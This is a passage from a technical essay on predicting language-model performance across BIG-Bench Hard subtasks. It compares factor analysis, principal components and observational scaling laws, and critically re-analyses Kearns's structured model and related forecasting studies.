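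The multiple-choice threshold could still matter there, but only if many questions cross it at about the same scale. Otherwise the average rises gradually, even though each question's score changes abruptly. Web of lies questions all follow one template, so they may well cross together. Ruin names requires knowing many different films and bands, which models probably learn at different scales. This would fit with size predicting Ruin names best and Web of lies worst, although two subtasks are weak evidence.

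To test this, someone could rescore the subtasks with the Brier score, since the leaderboard's software calculates a probability for every option. On Web of lies, however, improvement would still come late even on this smooth measure, because errors accumulate. The table assumes that a model gives the right answer a probability equal to its accuracy. A perfect Brier score is 0, and a model that gives both answers equal probability scores 0.25.

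| Accuracy per step | Accuracy after four steps | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50.0% | 0.250 |
| 70% | 51.3% | 0.237 |
| 80% | 56.5% | 0.189 |
| 90% | 70.5% | 0.087 |
| 99% | 96.1% | 0.002 |

Raising accuracy per step from 50% to 70% is about 40% of the way to 99%, but it brings only about 5% of the improvement in the Brier score. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo would then be right that the underlying skill grows steadily, but we would have to score the steps to see this, because changing how we score the final answer would barely reveal it.

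The advice to use more test questions is practical for Web of lies, because a program can generate as many as needed. Distinguishing a true accuracy of 51% from the 50% expected by guessing, with a margin of two standard errors, takes about 10,000 questions. A test of that size would show whether small models are making progress too small to detect with 250 questions.

Temporal sequences may test a skill that models either have or lack. A model that learns to pick the one option that matches no sighting can answer nearly every question, and one that hasn't learned this may be left guessing among four. If so, models of the same size would mostly score near 25% or near 100%, with few in between. The very large errors on the top scores in Kearns's data are consistent with this but don't prove it. If 30% of models of a certain size had the skill and the rest guessed, the average score would be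 about 47%, but hardly any model would score that. A useful forecast would then give the probability that a model has learned the skill instead of a single expected score.

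## Extracting shared abilities from subtask scores

Models that do well on one BBH subtask tend to do well on others, which suggests that a few abilities account for the separate scores. Kearns measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two subtasks rank the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The average over all pairs of his 19 subtasks is 0.64. The correlation is 0.93 between Penguins in a table and Reasoning about colored objects, which both involve questions about the attributes of listed things, but only 0.11 between Sports understanding and Web of lies.

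Random error lowers correlations, but it can't fully explain that last figure. Chance would have to make up roughly 97% of the variation in Web of lies scores to bring a correlation of 0.64 down to 0.11, but model size alone accounts for 12% of that variation. The two subtasks probably depend on different things.

Larger models tend to do better at everything, so size contributes to these correlations. If size accounts for 31% of the variation in scores on each of two subtasks, it would by itself produce a correlation of 0.31 between them. If the actual correlation is 0.64, the correlation among models of the same size is (0.64 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31), or 0.48. Kearns's average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48 when he removed the effect of size, and the correlations for some pairs became slightly negative.

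### Principal components and latent factors

Factor analysis treats each score as the result of one or more unobserved abilities, called latent factors, plus an error that belongs to that subtask alone. With a single ability, the formula is

score = loading × ability + error

Scores and abilities are measured in standard deviations from the average, and a subtask's loading is its correlation with the ability. The correlation between two subtasks is then the product of their loadings.

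Suppose Object counting has a correlation of 0.72 with Penguins in a table and 0.45 with Snarks, and the correlation between Penguins in a table and Snarks is 0.40. Loadings of 0.9 for Object counting, 0.8 for Penguins in a table and 0.5 for Snarks reproduce all three correlations, since each is the product of two loadings, such as 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Squaring a subtask's loading gives the share of its variation that comes from the ability.

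Principal component analysis has no error term. It looks for the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of their total variation as possible. On the same three correlations, the two methods give different results:

| | Object counting | Penguins in a table | Snarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factor loading | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Variation due to the ability | 81% | 64% | 25% |
| Variation due to error | 19% | 36% | 75% |
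| Correlation with first principal component | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.71 |

The principal component tracks the Snarks score more closely than the factor does, because it includes that score along with its error. The difference matters when a language model has an unusual result. If a model is average on the first two subtasks and two standard deviations above average on Snarks, the principal component places its ability 0.69 standard deviations above average. The factor model treats most of the Snarks result as error and places the ability only 0.18 standard deviations above average.

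"Error" here covers everything specific to one subtask. For Snarks, that includes real skill at recognising sarcasm as well as luck and quirks of the prompt. Excluding it from the shared ability makes sense for predicting other subtasks, but not for predicting Snarks itself.

*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on 60 models and 44 tasks. Several of the principal components depended mainly on a single task, whereas each factor depended on several. The paper also compared each model's average factor score and average component score with its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The correlation was 0.73 for factors and 0.28 for components. This second comparison is weak evidence because it covers only 13 models, an equal average gives the least important component as much weight as the most important one,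 and a plain average of the task scores did better than either, at about 0.86.

### Observational scaling laws

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used principal components to make forecasts across many families of models. A family is a set of models of different sizes that a developer built in much the same way, such as Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Their method has three equations:

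B ≈ γ · S

S ≈ θ log C + ν

log(E / (1 − E)) ≈ β · S + α

In the first equation, B is a model's error rate on a standard benchmark, S is a list of the model's abilities, and γ is the weight of each ability in that benchmark. The dot means multiplying each ability by its weight and adding up the results. The second equation relates the abilities to training compute, C. Each model family has its own θ, which is how much ability it gains per unit increase in the logarithm of compute, and its own starting level, ν. In the third equation, E is the error rate on the task to be predicted, and β and α are the same for all families.

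Suppose there is one ability, and families X and Y both gain 10 points of it for every tenfold increase in compute. At 10^22 operations, X has 20 points and Y has 30, so X needs 10^23 operations to reach 30. The third equation then gives the X model at 10^23 operations and the Y model at 10^22 the same score on a new task, even though the X model used ten times as much compute.

Ruan and colleagues don't need to know a model's compute to make such a prediction, because they calculate S directly from the benchmark scores. They can therefore include models such as GPT-4, whose compute is undisclosed. Across 77 base models from 21 families, the first principal component captured nearly 80% of the variation in benchmark scores, and the first three together captured about 97%. Within families whose models had comparable training, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute,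 with R² above 0.9.

That is a much closer fit than Kearns found between model size and any BBH subtask. The comparison isn't exact, since one figure is for a component of several benchmarks and the other is for a single subtask. But it suggests that much of the scatter around a curve based on size comes from differences between model families and in later training.

A drawback of the method is that someone has to train and test a model before its abilities can go into the third equation. Forecasting a larger model that doesn't exist yet means using the second equation, and most families have only three to five models from which to estimate θ and ν. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, therefore let all families share the same rate of improvement and differ only in their starting level. For each ability,

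ability = family's starting level + b₁ log s + b₂ log t + b₃ (log s)(log t)

where s is the number of parameters and t the amount of training text. One tested model is enough to estimate a new family's starting level. The price is an assumption that could be wrong, namely that no family gains more than another from the same increase in size or text.

Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) developed the idea further in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, using 285 models and 12 benchmarks, including BBH as a whole. They added abilities one at a time and kept four, because a measure that weighs fit against complexity improved sharply up to three abilities and levelled off after four.

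### One general ability or several

Researchers disagree about how many abilities subtask scores reflect. Psychologists have had the same dispute about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that scores on very different mental tests correlate and proposed a single general intelligence to explain the correlation.

The language-model studies behind this dispute vary greatly in size. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed HELM, a collection of tests from Stanford. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023, revised 2024) used the OpenLLM Leaderboard. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer) and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh) followed in 2026.

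| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors, the largest with 33% of shared variation |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | One factor with 66% of variation, plus a smaller one |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Eight factors |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component with 90% of variation |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor with 75% of variation |

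The percentages aren't directly comparable, because studies can report different figures for the same data. In the three-subtask example, the single ability accounts for 100% of the variation that the subtasks share but only 57% of their total variation, while the first principal component captures 69% of the total.

The number of abilities found also depends on the choice of tests. Maimon and colleagues included summarisation, sentiment and ethical judgement, while Haznitrama and colleagues analysed ten standard benchmarks for leading models' capabilities. Haznitrama and colleagues interpret the dominance of one factor as a sign that current benchmarks are largely redundant. When they gave a small group of models visual pattern puzzles, the scores barely correlated (0.09) with the models' average on standard benchmarks. Adding enough tests like that would weaken the general factor.

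The choice of models also matters. A mix of old and new models will show a strong general factor because the new ones are better at nearly everything. Krakauer checked for this by subtracting a straight-line trend over release dates from each benchmark's scores. The first component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%, so most of it remained.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened as developers have begun to specialise. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among those released in the next six months, and 64% among those released later, after models that reason at length had arrived. These groups contain only eight, seven and four models, so the decline could easily be due to which models happened to be in each.

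After Krakauer removed the first component from five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. This further evidence for specialisation is weaker than it seems. When all benchmarks have nearly equal weight in a component, as they do here, removing it forces each model's remaining scores to add up to about zero, so a score above zero on one benchmark must be offset by scores below zero on others. With five equally variable benchmarks, the average correlation has to be about −1/4, whether or not developers specialise.

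### Kearns's structured model

Kearns takes a different view of the general factor. He argues that it largely stands for model size, and that earlier researchers found it because they borrowed their methods from the study of people, who have no equivalent of a parameter count. His structured model therefore includes size explicitly:

ability = w × log n + residual

transformed score = sum of (loading × ability) + error

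Here n is the number of parameters, and each ability has its own w. The transformed score is the score rescaled so that a logistic curve becomes a straight line. Two language models with 8 billion parameters have the same w × log n but can have different residuals, so the statistical model allows one to be more capable than the other. Unlike Maia Polo and colleagues' model, it does not include the amount of training text or the model family.

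In his first experiment, Kearns fitted four versions of a five-factor model, with and without size, and with raw and transformed scores. He chose five factors by checking how many stood out from those in random data. The plain version, with raw scores and no size, had one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variation and the highest loading on 15 of the 19 subtasks. A second factor had 16%. In the structured version, with size and transformed scores, three factors shared most of the variation:

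| Factor | Share | Subtasks with the strongest loadings | R² with size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 41% | Object counting, Penguins in a table, Date understanding, Boolean expressions, Movie recommendation | 0.38 |
| 2 | 36% | Snarks, Ruin names, Causal judgement; more moderately, Logical deduction and Formal fallacies | 0.55 |
| 3 | 14% | Temporal sequences, Tracking shuffled objects | 0.42 |

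Kearns interprets the first factor as simple counting, parsing and detecting sentiment, the second as intuition about meaning with some reasoning, and the third as multi-step reasoning while keeping track of a changing situation. The third interpretation seems plausible, but the first is harder to accept because finding a film similar to those in a given list has little to do with evaluating a logical formula.

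The factors may partly reflect how difficult the subtasks are, rather than which abilities they share. Kearns reports that each factor starts to rise at a larger model size than the one before. If small models can do Object counting but only the largest can do Tracking shuffled objects, their scores will separate different groups of models. Factor analysis may then put the two subtasks on different factors even if they depend on the same ability. Transforming the scores should reduce this effect, but it also magnifies noise near the chance floor.

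### What split the dominant factor

Transforming the scores, rather than including size, appears to have split the dominant factor in Kearns's results. The version with transformed scores but without size already had three main factors, with 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variation, almost the same as in the structured model. Kearns concludes that including size shows the general factor to be an illusion, but his main comparison adds size and transforms the scores at the same time.

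The percentages are also a poor guide to whether a general ability exists, because factor analysis does not determine them uniquely. When there are two or more factors, we can replace them with certain mixtures of themselves and reproduce the correlations equally well. Statisticians call this rotation. The table gives two descriptions of the same pair of subtasks:

| | Ability 1 | Ability 2 | General ability | Contrast |
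| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object counting | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Ruin names | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.78 | −0.35 |
| Share of shared variation | 50% | 50% | 83% | 17% |

To get the correlation between the subtasks, we multiply their loadings on each factor and add the products. The result is 0.48 in both descriptions, although one has two equally important abilities and the other has a dominant general ability. No amount of data on these scores could show which description is right.

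Cai and colleagues decide in advance that certain benchmarks each measure only one ability, and they use BBH to represent logical and linguistic reasoning. This makes the factors easier to name, but some BBH subtasks hardly correlate with each other in Kearns's data, which is good reason to doubt that BBH measures a single ability.

Several factors can also coexist with a general one if they correlate. In Burnell and colleagues' analysis, the largest factor correlated at 0.43 and 0.51 with the other two. Kearns's model also allows its factors to correlate, so its three factors could still share a common source.

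### Why the measures of fit disagree

Kearns's other argument for including size is that it improves the statistical model. Whether it does depends on the measure. These are the results for the two versions with transformed scores:

| Measure | Without size | With size | Better if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chi-squared | 1,547 | 2,127 | lower |
| RMSEA | 0.062 | 0.068 | lower |
| CFI | 0.984 | 0.978 | higher |
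| AIC | 222,038 | 218,743 | lower |
| BIC | 222,703 | 219,439 | lower |

The first three are absolute measures, which compare the correlations that the model implies with those in the data. AIC and BIC reward a model for making the observed scores probable and penalise it for each number it has to estimate:

AIC = 2d − 2 log(likelihood)

BIC = d log(m) − 2 log(likelihood)

Here d is the number of estimated quantities and m is the number of language models, 4,395. The likelihood is the probability density of the observed scores under the fitted model.

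Absolute fit gets worse because the structured model has to reproduce the relation between size and each of the 19 subtasks, as well as the relations among the subtasks, with only five new coefficients. The rise in chi-squared suggests that size affects some subtasks in ways that don't pass through the five abilities. For example, Movie recommendation will not fit if larger language models know more films than expected from their general skills. The loss of fit is small, though, and both versions meet the usual standards for an acceptable model.

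AIC and BIC improve for a simpler reason. The version with size calculates how probable the scores are once we know how large each model is, while the other version has to do without that information. Someone who knows children's ages will likewise predict their heights better than someone who doesn't. The AIC figures imply that adding five coefficients raised the logarithm of the likelihood by about 1,650. That is roughly what we would expect if the abilities and the logarithm of size shared 53% of their variation, since

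4,395 × −½ log(1 − 0.53) ≈ 1,660

The improvement confirms that size is related to performance, as the curves for single subtasks had already shown. It is not evidence that several abilities describe the scores better than one general ability, because both versions have five factors. A fairer test would compare a model with one general ability to a model with several, and include size in both.

Kearns's model may still be useful for prediction. It had lower average errors than principal components on held-out subtasks, although the difference was not statistically significant.

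### Whether the general ability is only size

An ability can be real and still correlate with model size. Reading ability correlates strongly with age among schoolchildren, and growing older is part of how they acquire it. If larger models are more capable in general, a real general ability should correlate with size. In Kearns's equations, every ability depends on size, and he accepts his second factor as a capability even though its R² with size, 0.55, is higher than the dominant factor's 0.47.

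The general factor in Kearns's data reflects more than model size, since it shrinks but does not disappear when he removes the effect of size. The first principal component captured as much variation as 11.7 of the 19 subtasks (62% of the total) before the removal and 9.3 (49%) after it. Unlike the shares of the factors, these figures do not depend on rotation.

Size also predicts scores too weakly to produce the correlations by itself. The correlation it can create between two subtasks is the square root of the product of their R² values, which for Ruin names and Web of lies is √(0.52 × 0.12), or 0.25. Size alone could not give any pair a correlation above 0.52, yet the average correlation is 0.64. In Ilić and Gignac's data, size accounted for only 25% of the variation in the general factor.

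A weaker form of Kearns's claim could still be right. Parameter count is an incomplete measure of scale, and some of the variation that remains after controlling for it must come from the amount and quality of the training text. Estimates of a model's "reasoning ability" from benchmark scores may therefore mostly reflect how much its developer spent. Burnell and colleagues found that size was related to all three of their factors, but not equally, so comparing models of similar scale would better show how the abilities differ.

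One can also accept the general factor as a summary without thinking that it causes anything. Krakauer makes this distinction, which goes back to the psychologist Godfrey Thomson's 1916 objection to Spearman. If each test draws on many small skills and the tests share some of them, all the scores will correlate even without a single underlying ability. On BBH, such skills could include counting, knowing ordinary English and following a list. The distinction matters little for predicting scores while models develop these skills together. It matters more if a developer trains one skill separately, because improving that skill would raise only the scores that depend on it, whereas improving a general ability would raise all of them.

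Subtask scores may also be correlated because the leaderboard scored all 19 subtasks in the same way, by comparing the probabilities that a model gave to the listed options. A model that handles this format badly, perhaps because it tends to favour the first option, will lose marks on many subtasks. Factor analysis would count that weakness as part of a shared ability, because the error term only covers what is specific to one subtask. Researchers could find out how much the format contributes by having the same models write out their answers to some of the subtasks and checking whether the correlations with the others fall.

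## Predicting a subtask from the others

If a few shared abilities lie behind the subtask scores, a model's results on 18 subtasks should predict its result on the nineteenth. Kearns tested this in his second experiment, which compares his structured model with the principal components of Ruan and colleagues. For each subtask, he went through five steps:

1. He set the subtask's scores aside.
2. He estimated five abilities for every language model from the other 18 subtasks, once with the structured model and once with principal components.
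3. He ranked the language models by their score on the held-out subtask, and kept the lowest 80% for fitting and the top 20% for testing.
4. He fitted a linear regression to the lower group, which gives each ability a weight in predicting the transformed score.
5. He used those weights to predict the scores of the top group, about 880 models, and calculated the mean squared error.

He repeated this 19 times, so that each subtask was the held-out one once. For comparison, he also made forecasts from model size alone. These are the errors on the top 20% of scores for some of the subtasks:

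| Held-out subtask | Structured model | Principal components | Size alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penguins in a table | 0.082 | 0.094 | 1.112 |
| Logical deduction | 0.096 | 0.103 | 1.326 |
| Ruin names | 0.351 | 0.974 | 1.816 |
| Navigate | 0.504 | 1.260 | 3.926 |
| Object counting | 0.661 | 0.470 | 0.783 |
| Sports understanding | 1.612 | 1.379 | 2.041 |
| Web of lies | 4.835 | 5.500 | 7.084 |
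| Temporal sequences | 5.879 | 10.087 | 25.289 |
| Average of all 19 | 1.156 | 1.473 | 3.561 |

Performance on other subtasks predicted a subtask better than model size did. Both methods had a smaller error than the size-only forecast on all 19 subtasks, and on average their errors were less than half as large.

Much of that improvement seems to come from knowing how good a model is overall. The first principal component captured at least 73% of the variation in each of the 19 runs. When Geometric shapes was held out, this component was also the only one that varied much with the scores to be predicted.

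Penguins in a table is unusually easy to predict because the 18 subtasks used as predictors include its closest match, Reasoning about colored objects. A forecaster may have no such close match for a new kind of task.

### What the errors mean

These errors are on the transformed scale that Kearns uses, not in percentage points. The full formula for that scale is

transformed score = β + (1/α) × log[(score − c) / (1 − score)]

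where β and α are again the midpoint and steepness of the subtask's curve. To get a feel for the numbers, we can set α to 1, take the square root of the mean squared error, and convert a forecast that is too low by that amount back into a percentage. β makes no difference, since it shifts the forecast and the real score equally.

| Held-out subtask | Typical error, transformed | Real score | Forecast |
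| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penguins in a table | 0.29 | 80% | 75% |
| Web of lies | 2.20 | 80% | 57% |
| Temporal sequences | 2.42 | 90% | 52% |
| Temporal sequences | 2.42 | 99% | 90% |

The forecasts for Penguins in a table have little room to improve, because sampling error alone would contribute about 0.05 to the squared error, more than half of the total, for a model that scores 80% on its 146 questions. The forecasts for Web of lies, where errors probably accumulate over several steps, would be of little use for judging whether a model can do the task. The usefulness of the forecasts for Temporal sequences depends on how high the scores are, because the same transformed error corresponds to 38 points at 90% and only 9 points at 99%.

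Errors on different subtasks may not be on the same scale. The formula divides by α, so halving α doubles every distance between transformed scores and quadruples every squared error. If Kearns used each subtask's own fitted steepness, as the formula implies, a subtask with a flat curve gets larger errors for that reason alone. The errors of 5.879 for Temporal sequences and 0.082 for Penguins in a table would then not mean that the first is 72 times as hard to predict. The average over all subtasks would also give more weight to those with flat curves.

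Dividing one method's error by another's on the same subtask cancels the scale. The structured model's error is 7% of the size-only error on Penguins in a table, 23% on Temporal sequences, 68% on Web of lies and 84% on Object counting. Knowing a model's other scores therefore helps a lot on Temporal sequences, even though the remaining error there is the largest of all. It helps least on Object counting, where the size-only forecast was already fairly accurate. These ratios measure improvement over the size-only forecast rather than accuracy, but they are a fairer basis for comparing subtasks than the raw errors.

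### Scores at chance and at 100%

Perfect scores and scores at or below the chance floor have no value on the transformed scale, so Kearns would have had to drop them or replace them with values slightly inside the limits. Scores at the floor are in the lowest 80%, so they influence the weights, while perfect scores are in the top 20% and count toward the test error.

The value substituted for a perfect score can affect the error more than the quality of the forecast does. Suppose the forecast for Temporal sequences is 98% and the model answers every question correctly. Most people would call that a good prediction. With α at 1, replacing the perfect score with 99.9% gives a squared error of 9.1, while replacing it with 99.99% gives 28.4. Even without perfect scores, going from 248 to 249 correct answers out of 250 moves the transformed score by 0.70. The large errors on Temporal sequences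 could therefore come partly from models that had nearly mastered it. A table of errors in percentage points would show whether they do.

On 13 of the 19 subtasks, the structured model's test error is smaller than its error on the scores used for fitting, whereas a forecast normally does worse on data it wasn't fitted to. On Boolean expressions, the error is 1.056 on the fitting scores and 0.206 on the test scores. This is probably because the fitting scores include those of models barely above chance, and the transformation magnifies the noise in those scores.

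### Whether the structured model predicts better

The structured model's average error is 22% lower than that of principal components, but one subtask, Temporal sequences, accounts for 70% of the difference. Without that subtask, the structured model's average error is 10% lower (0.894 versus 0.995). The structured model does better on 12 of the 19 subtasks and worse on the other seven, which include Object counting, Date understanding and Sports understanding.

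Kearns reports that the difference is not statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.637. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 64% of the time. His figure matches a test that treats the two lists of 19 errors as unrelated samples. But both lists cover the same subtasks, and a subtask that is hard for one method is usually hard for the other. A paired test removes this shared variation by using the difference between the two errors on each subtask.

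| Comparison | Result | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unpaired test, as reported | 1.156 against 1.473 | 0.64 |
| Paired test | average difference of 0.317 | 0.18 |
| Paired test without Temporal sequences | average difference of 0.101 | 0.16 |
| Number of subtasks won | 12 of 19 | 0.36 |
| Paired test on the ratio of errors | typically 10% lower | 0.26 |

The last four rows are calculated from his published errors. The calculation based on ratios is probably the fairest, because differences in scale between subtasks don't affect it. None of the p-values is below the conventional threshold of 0.05. They are all approximate, because the 19 results are not independent. The results involve the same language models, and each subtask helps to predict the others. The structured model may well be slightly better, but the experiment does not establish this.

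Even if the structured model predicted clearly better than the principal components, the comparison would not show why. Kearns argues that abilities generalise better when the statistical model allows for error specific to each subtask, but his two methods also differ in their inputs. The structured model uses transformed scores and each language model's size, while the principal components come from raw scores and do not include size. He followed Ruan and colleagues in using raw scores, which is reasonable for testing their method as they designed it. Calculating principal components from the transformed scores and adding size to the regression would isolate the effect of the error term.

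Both methods also used information that a real forecaster would lack. Kearns estimated the abilities from all 4,395 language models, including those in the test group, so the strongest models' results on the other subtasks helped define the abilities. Ruan and colleagues avoided this in their own forecasts by calculating the components from only the weaker models and then applying the same weights to the stronger ones. The effect on Kearns's results may be small because he used thousands of models, but his test is not quite a forecast of unseen models.

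### Forecasts of new kinds of task

Ruan and colleagues had tackled a harder problem in 2024, using standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming to predict performance on quite different tasks. They usually fitted their curves to the 47 base models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B (8.4 × 10^22 operations) and tested the curves on the other 30.

The first tests used four BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers. Curves based on three principal components predicted roughly where models would go from near-chance to high scores, even when the models used for fitting did poorly. Forecasts from training compute were much less accurate, and those from model size were worse still.

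For the two arithmetic tasks, they lowered the cut-off to a quarter of the usual compute, because too many of the weaker models already had nearly perfect scores. They also removed the mathematics test GSM8K from the benchmarks used for prediction. Both changes made the test harder and more informative. When they varied the cut-off, three principal components still had a clearly lower overall error than compute or size in seven of eight set-ups, so the results didn't depend on one choice of cut-off.

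The method did less well on a task in which a model transcribes words into phonetic symbols. The forecast had the right general shape but did not match the actual rise, possibly because none of the standard benchmarks tests anything similar. Web of lies might pose the same problem on BBH, since its scores correlate unusually weakly with those of some other subtasks.

The second set of forecasts covered agents, language models that carry out tasks over many steps by taking actions and responding to the results. Ruan and colleagues used two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, and held out the top 10% of models on each. From the weaker models, they accurately predicted the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and of GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The programming benchmark HumanEval had a large weight in both forecasts.

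That result was impressive at the time, but the test group had only two or three models. When the researchers held out the top 20% on AgentBench instead, the forecasts followed the trend but were somewhat too low. The weight on HumanEval doesn't prove that learning to program makes a model a better agent, since both abilities could improve for the same reason.

### Forecasting the gain from written reasoning

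The third set of forecasts is the closest to BBH. Ruan and colleagues fitted one curve to scores without chain of thought and another to scores with it, so the distance between the curves predicts how much written reasoning will help a stronger model. They did this mainly for GSM8K and repeated it for BBH, where they adjusted each task's score for chance and averaged the results. Their fitted curves for BBH are

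without written reasoning: log[score / (1 − score)] = 1.26 log₁₀ C − 4.87

with written reasoning: log[score / (1 − score)] = 1.62 log₁₀ C − 5.03

where C is the compute, in units of 10^21 operations, that a Llama 2 model would need to match the model in question. The formulas give these predictions:

| Equivalent Llama 2 compute | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
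| 8.4 × 10^22 (Llama 2 7B) | 8% | 13% |
| 8.4 × 10^23 (Llama 2 70B) | 23% | 43% |
| 8.4 × 10^24 | 52% | 79% |

The gain from written reasoning grows with model size, from about 5 points to 20 and then 27. Someone who tested only the smallest model might have concluded that the technique was hardly useful.

Training compute alone also gave reasonable forecasts of the BBH average. This surprised Ruan and colleagues, who suggest that averaging over many tasks removed much of the noise. The principal components still gave better forecasts than compute for models without written reasoning and for Microsoft's Phi models, which were trained partly on text written by other models and score unusually well for their compute. All of these forecasts are of the BBH average, so they don't show how well the method predicts a single subtask.

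### Checks on newer models

A forecast is more convincing if the researchers could not have adjusted it to fit the results. In May 2024, Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas and promised to check them on future models. By September, they had collected 20 new models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2 72B. The formulas for the emergent tasks remained accurate. Those for gains from chain of thought gave reasonable forecasts, although the predictions without chain of thought were somewhat off. In both cases, principal components were better predictors than compute.

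They also tried the method on three harder benchmarks from the second version of the OpenLLM Leaderboard, including BBH. Its forecasts for larger models were again reasonable and better than those based on compute. This was a weaker check, because they fitted new curves after the results were available. It is also unclear which models they used for fitting, because they give a cut-off of 8.4 × 10^21 operations for BBH but describe the cut-offs as higher than usual. The exponent is probably a misprint.

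The most useful later test is by Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They took 38 models from the leaderboard, sorted them by release date and divided them into four groups. They fitted curves to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The targets were the leaderboard's six benchmarks, including BBH. When predicting a benchmark, they left it out of the calculation of the principal component and used only models that were already available. The table gives the typical error (the root of the mean squared error) over all six:

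| Predictor | Error in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| First principal component of the other benchmarks | 6.8 |
| Rating on Chatbot Arena | 8.0 |
| Training compute | 10.2 |
| Release date | 14.6 |

This test is closer to real forecasting than Kearns's, because it predicts the scores of later models rather than those of models that happened to score highly. It also reports errors in usable units. But it is much smaller, and some of its test periods lasted only about two months, so it provides little evidence about forecasts a year or more ahead. The figures are averages over six whole benchmarks, and single subtasks would probably be harder to predict.

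Pimpale and colleagues wanted to forecast the scores of future models, which had no test results, so they first predicted the principal component from the release date and then the benchmark score from the component. On the best models of each period, this gave an error of 8.2 points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted the score directly from the date. When they started from compute instead, the same two-step method reduced the error only from 11.9 points to 10.5. These comparisons are uncertain because few models were among the best of their period. For their actual forecasts of agents, they used Chatbot Arena ratings instead of the component, because many leading models lacked the necessary benchmark scores.

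Better training can make a curve based on compute out of date, which is one reason to predict from measured abilities instead. Zhang and colleagues found that on competition mathematics, the best score at a given level of compute kept rising from one generation of models to the next. If better training also raises a model's scores on other tests, a forecast based on those tests will reflect at least some of the improvement.

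Cai and colleagues argue that the original method fits poorly and predicts weakly because it needs separate coefficients for every combination of model family and benchmark. That objection applies mainly to forecasts from compute, and less to predicting one test from others, because there Ruan and colleagues use the same weights for every family.

The alternative by Cai and colleagues would also solve part of the problem with scores near chance. Their formula sets the expected score above the chance floor but allows the observed score to vary around the expected one. A weak model can therefore score 47% on a two-option test through bad luck, and that score needs no replacement. Perfect scores would still need some adjustment, because the formula's probability distribution does not handle exactly 100%.

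Their method also produces a range for each forecast. It repeatedly draws plausible values for the coefficients, the model family's abilities and the resulting score, then reports the range that contains most of the drawn scores. A range would be helpful for a subtask like Web of lies, where a single predicted score could easily be 20 points off. So far, Cai and colleagues have applied the method only to BBH as a whole, not to its subtasks.

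## Choosing subtasks to predict a wider set of evaluations

Someone who has run a new model only on BBH may want to predict its scores on many other tests. Ye and colleagues studied this problem on BIG-bench, and their results suggest that BBH is a poor choice of subtasks for this. The models they studied date from 2020 to 2022, so the scores are out of date, but the method works for any table of model scores on different tests.

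### How the predictor works

The 56,143 records cover 51 models from six families: OpenAI's GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher, and Google's PaLM, BIG-G Sparse and two versions of BIG-G. Each record gives a model's score on one of 313 subtasks with zero, one, two, three or five worked examples in the prompt. The records cover about 70% of the 79,815 possible combinations of model, subtask and number of examples.

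The predictor is a small neural network that is given each subtask only as a label, without any of the questions. It has to learn from other models' scores what each label implies.

For comparison, Ye and colleagues tried a much simpler method, which starts with the overall average score and adds a fixed amount for the model and another for the subtask. If the average is 40%, the model typically scores 5 points above it and scores on the subtask are typically 20 points below it, the forecast is 25%. This method can't represent a model that is unusually good at one kind of task.

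They tested both methods by hiding different parts of the table. The last column gives the correlation between the network's forecasts and the real scores within each subtask, averaged over subtasks.

| Hidden results | R², simple method | R², network | Correlation within a subtask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random records | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| All records of a model on a subtask | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
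| All records of a family on a subtask | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| All records of several families on a group of subtasks | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.62 |

Hiding all of a model's records on a subtask prevents the network from using that model's scores with other numbers of worked examples, but it can still use the scores of larger and smaller models from the same family. Hiding the whole family's records on the subtask leaves only other families' results on it and the family's own results on other subtasks, some of which may be very similar to the hidden one.

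The last test most resembles evaluating a new model family, because the network had no results from the hidden families on about a third of the subtasks. Its typical error was 8.4 percentage points, compared with 5.0 for random records.

An R² of 0.86 overstates how useful the forecasts are for choosing between models. Part of it comes from knowing that some subtasks are easier than others, which is why even the simple method reaches an R² of 0.62. Within a subtask, where only differences between models and prompts matter, the correlation is 0.62, or only 0.39 when squared.

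### The search for a small set

In that test, models from the new families had still been evaluated on about two thirds of the subtasks. Ye and colleagues next tested how few subtasks would be enough to predict a new family's results on the rest. They chose between 4 and 42 subtasks, trained the network on other families' results plus the new family's results on the chosen subtasks, and predicted the new family's results on the remaining ones. They repeated this 30 times with different families held out.

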